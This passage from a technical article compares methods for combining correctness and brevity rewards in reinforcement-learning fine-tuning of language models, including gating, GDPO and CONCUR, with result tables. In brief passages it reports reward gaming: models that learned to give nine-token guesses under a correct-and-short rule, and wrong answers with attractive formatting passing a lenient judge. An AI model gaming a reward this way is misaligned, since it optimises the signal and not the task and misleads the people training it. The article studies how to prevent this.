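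Gating shortened the 4B model's responses by 44% and nearly tripled the share that were both correct and short. It also lowered pass@4 by 5.3 points, compared with 2.8 for the smaller model. With the reward for negative answers, gating left pass@4 at 0.494 and 0.632, within noise of the results from training on correctness alone. With the 60-millisecond limit, programs ran 11% to 14% faster than after training on correctness alone and solved about as many problems.

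Two better-known remedies did worse in the same experiments. A weak penalty for drifting from the original model did not stop the brevity reward from dominating, and a penalty a hundred times stronger kept the model from learning much. Dropping the auxiliary reward from a random half of the groups left single-answer accuracy at 54% of the level reached with the correctness reward alone for the 1.7B model, and 40% for the 4B model.

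A gate must still give a high reward to a correct answer that lacks the auxiliary property. Li and colleagues also tested a rule that rewarded a response only if it was both correct and short. Both models ended up giving nine-token guesses, because long responses got no reward even when they were correct, while some short guesses happened to be correct.

The gated formula approaches this rule as λ grows. At λ = 1, the 1.7B model trained on correctness would earn an average of 0.18 under the formula, and the model that learned to guess would earn 0.12. At λ = 9, the model trained on correctness would earn 0.07, and the guessing model would still earn 0.12. The guessing model starts to earn more at about λ = 2.5. The theorem allows any positive λ because it assumes that guessing and working earn both rewards equally often, but the guessing model earned both far more often.

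Liu and colleagues gated their length reward in the same way, but added it to the correctness reward. The results below are for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME. Before training, its accuracy was 55.4% and 85.6% of its responses exceeded the limit.

| Method | Accuracy, ungated | Over the limit, ungated | Accuracy, gated | Over the limit, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
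| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Gating improved accuracy with both methods, and with GDPO accuracy rose above its starting level. Gating also made the declared weight a better guide to the reward's influence. As Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of the gated reward from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong responses rose steadily, which had not happened without the gate.

Gating does not stop λ from cancelling out in groups where every answer is right. All eight answers pass the gate, so they differ only in the auxiliary reward. In Li and colleagues' formula, λ affects the advantages only in groups that contain a wrong answer, a long right answer and a short right answer.

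This limitation helps explain why models lost accuracy in mathematics in Leng and colleagues' experiments, where all the length rewards were gated. When the primary reward could take intermediate values, responses scoring below one half could not earn more from the auxiliary reward than from the primary one. Li and colleagues' models probably lost less accuracy because they trained on much harder problems, which produced fewer groups in which all eight answers were right.

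A gate is also only as reliable as the reward that controls it. If a judge accepts wrong answers with attractive formatting, those answers pass the gate and can also receive the auxiliary reward.

### Correcting auxiliary scores that disagree with the primary reward

Leng and colleagues' method, CONCUR, trains the model on the same corrected auxiliary scores they use to detect disagreement between rewards. The correction ensures that a response with a higher primary reward never gets a lower auxiliary score than one with a lower primary reward, and that all responses with the maximum primary reward get the same auxiliary score.

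In this invented example, four programs pass different shares of their tests. Program A is too long to earn the length reward, and program D earns half of it. The last two columns show the sum of the normalized primary and auxiliary scores, before normalization over the batch.

| Program | Tests passed | Length reward | Normalized length score | Corrected length score | Total, GDPO | Total, CONCUR |
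|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 | −1.31 | +0.09 | −0.52 | +0.87 |
| B | 100% | 1 | +0.78 | +0.09 | +1.57 | +0.87 |
| C | 75% | 1 | +0.78 | +0.09 | +0.52 | −0.17 |
| D | 50% | 0.5 | −0.26 | −0.26 | −1.57 | −1.57 |

GDPO ranks C above A, although A passes every test and C does not. To correct this, CONCUR first averages the length scores of A and B, which gives both −0.26. C's length score is still higher than those of these better programs, so CONCUR averages all three and gets +0.09. D's length score is already lower, so it stays the same. The final totals rank the programs by their test results, with A and B tied.

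CONCUR does not normalize the corrected scores within the group again, since that would restore them to full size. If all eight answers to a mathematics problem are right, the corrected scores are all zero and length has no influence. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the totals are the correctness scores multiplied by a number between 1 and 2. CONCUR therefore nearly removes the length reward for mathematics.

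The next table compares CONCUR with GDPO trained with and without the auxiliary rewards. OLMo's overall score without auxiliary rewards is calculated from the changes on each task.

| Model and method | Mathematics | Writing | All 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GDPO | 41.3 | 62.3 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, no auxiliary rewards | 49.2 | 57.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, CONCUR | 48.8 | 68.6 | 58.7 |
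| Qwen3-8B-Base, GDPO | 46.6 | 66.2 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, no auxiliary rewards | 55.5 | 61.6 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, CONCUR | 56.4 | 73.6 | 64.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GDPO | 50.2 | 58.6 | 53.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B, no auxiliary rewards | 59.4 | 49.9 | 57.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B, CONCUR | 56.5 | 61.5 | 59.1 |

CONCUR scored more than four points above GDPO on average for every model. It kept most or all of the improvement in mathematics that came from removing the auxiliary rewards, without the loss in writing. Leng and colleagues also trained models with only the rule about order. These models gained at least 4.5 points over GDPO in writing, but in mathematics they scored at least 6.6 points below models trained with both rules. The rule that ties responses with the maximum reward therefore produced most of the gain in mathematics.

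Another method, PAPO, does the opposite. It leaves out the auxiliary difference between passing and failing responses but still ranks the passing ones by their auxiliary scores. Of the seven other methods tested, it had the lowest mathematics score on all three models. This is further evidence that ranking passing responses by length caused the damage.

CONCUR sacrifices brevity in correct mathematics answers. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average length reward for correct answers fell below its starting level during training, although it fell further without any auxiliary rewards. The method would be of little help to a team whose main aim is shorter solutions.

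An adaptive version of CONCUR removes the tie when an auxiliary reward agrees with the primary one more often than it disagrees. It measures agreement on passing responses with different primary rewards, so it cannot restore brevity in mathematics, where all right answers have the same primary reward. It can also remove the tie when agreement is very weak. For code on Qwen3-8B-Base, agreements outnumbered disagreements by only about one percentage point, but the adaptive version removed the tie at almost every step and scored 2.4 points below the standard version.

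The ordering rule can be too strict, because it lets even a tiny difference in the primary reward override the auxiliary one. If the primary reward is a judge's score, CONCUR makes the auxiliary reward follow the judge's mistakes too. The gains in writing were smaller under a second judge, which rated CONCUR's writing on OLMo below that of five of the seven other methods. All these results come from a single mixture of tasks.

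### What each method guarantees

The table shows the result of each method when the primary and brevity rewards are each 0 or 1. The auxiliary weight *w* is positive and below 1. For separate normalization, the table shows the advantages before the final normalization over the batch.

| Method | Eight wrong, one short: its advantage | Eight right, one too long: its advantage | Can a short wrong answer outrank a long right one? |
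|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum under GRPO | +2.47 | −2.47 | No |
| Separate normalization | +2.47*w* | −2.47*w* | Yes, if *w* is large enough |
| Weighted sum, unanimous groups discarded | No update | No update | No |
| Multiplicative reward, no filter | No update | −2.47 | No |
| Gating | No update | −2.47 | No |
| CONCUR with a gate | No update | No update | No |

These guarantees cover only the advantages within one group, so accuracy can still fall over a whole run. A weighted sum with *w* below 1, for example, never ranks a short wrong answer above a right one, but it can still reward a wrong answer for being short when the group contains no right answer. Discarding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong prevents this, but in mixed groups short wrong answers still score higher than long wrong ones.

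Gating and filtering work well together because gating removes the reward for short wrong answers and filtering removes the groups where only brevity matters. Unlike CONCUR, this combination still favours shorter right answers in mixed groups, and the designer can control how strongly. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* and Liu and colleagues' gated GDPO run both used a version of it, and both shortened responses substantially without lowering accuracy on AIME. The combination does not always preserve accuracy, however. Liu and colleagues' gated GRPO run used the same filtering and still ended two points below its starting accuracy.
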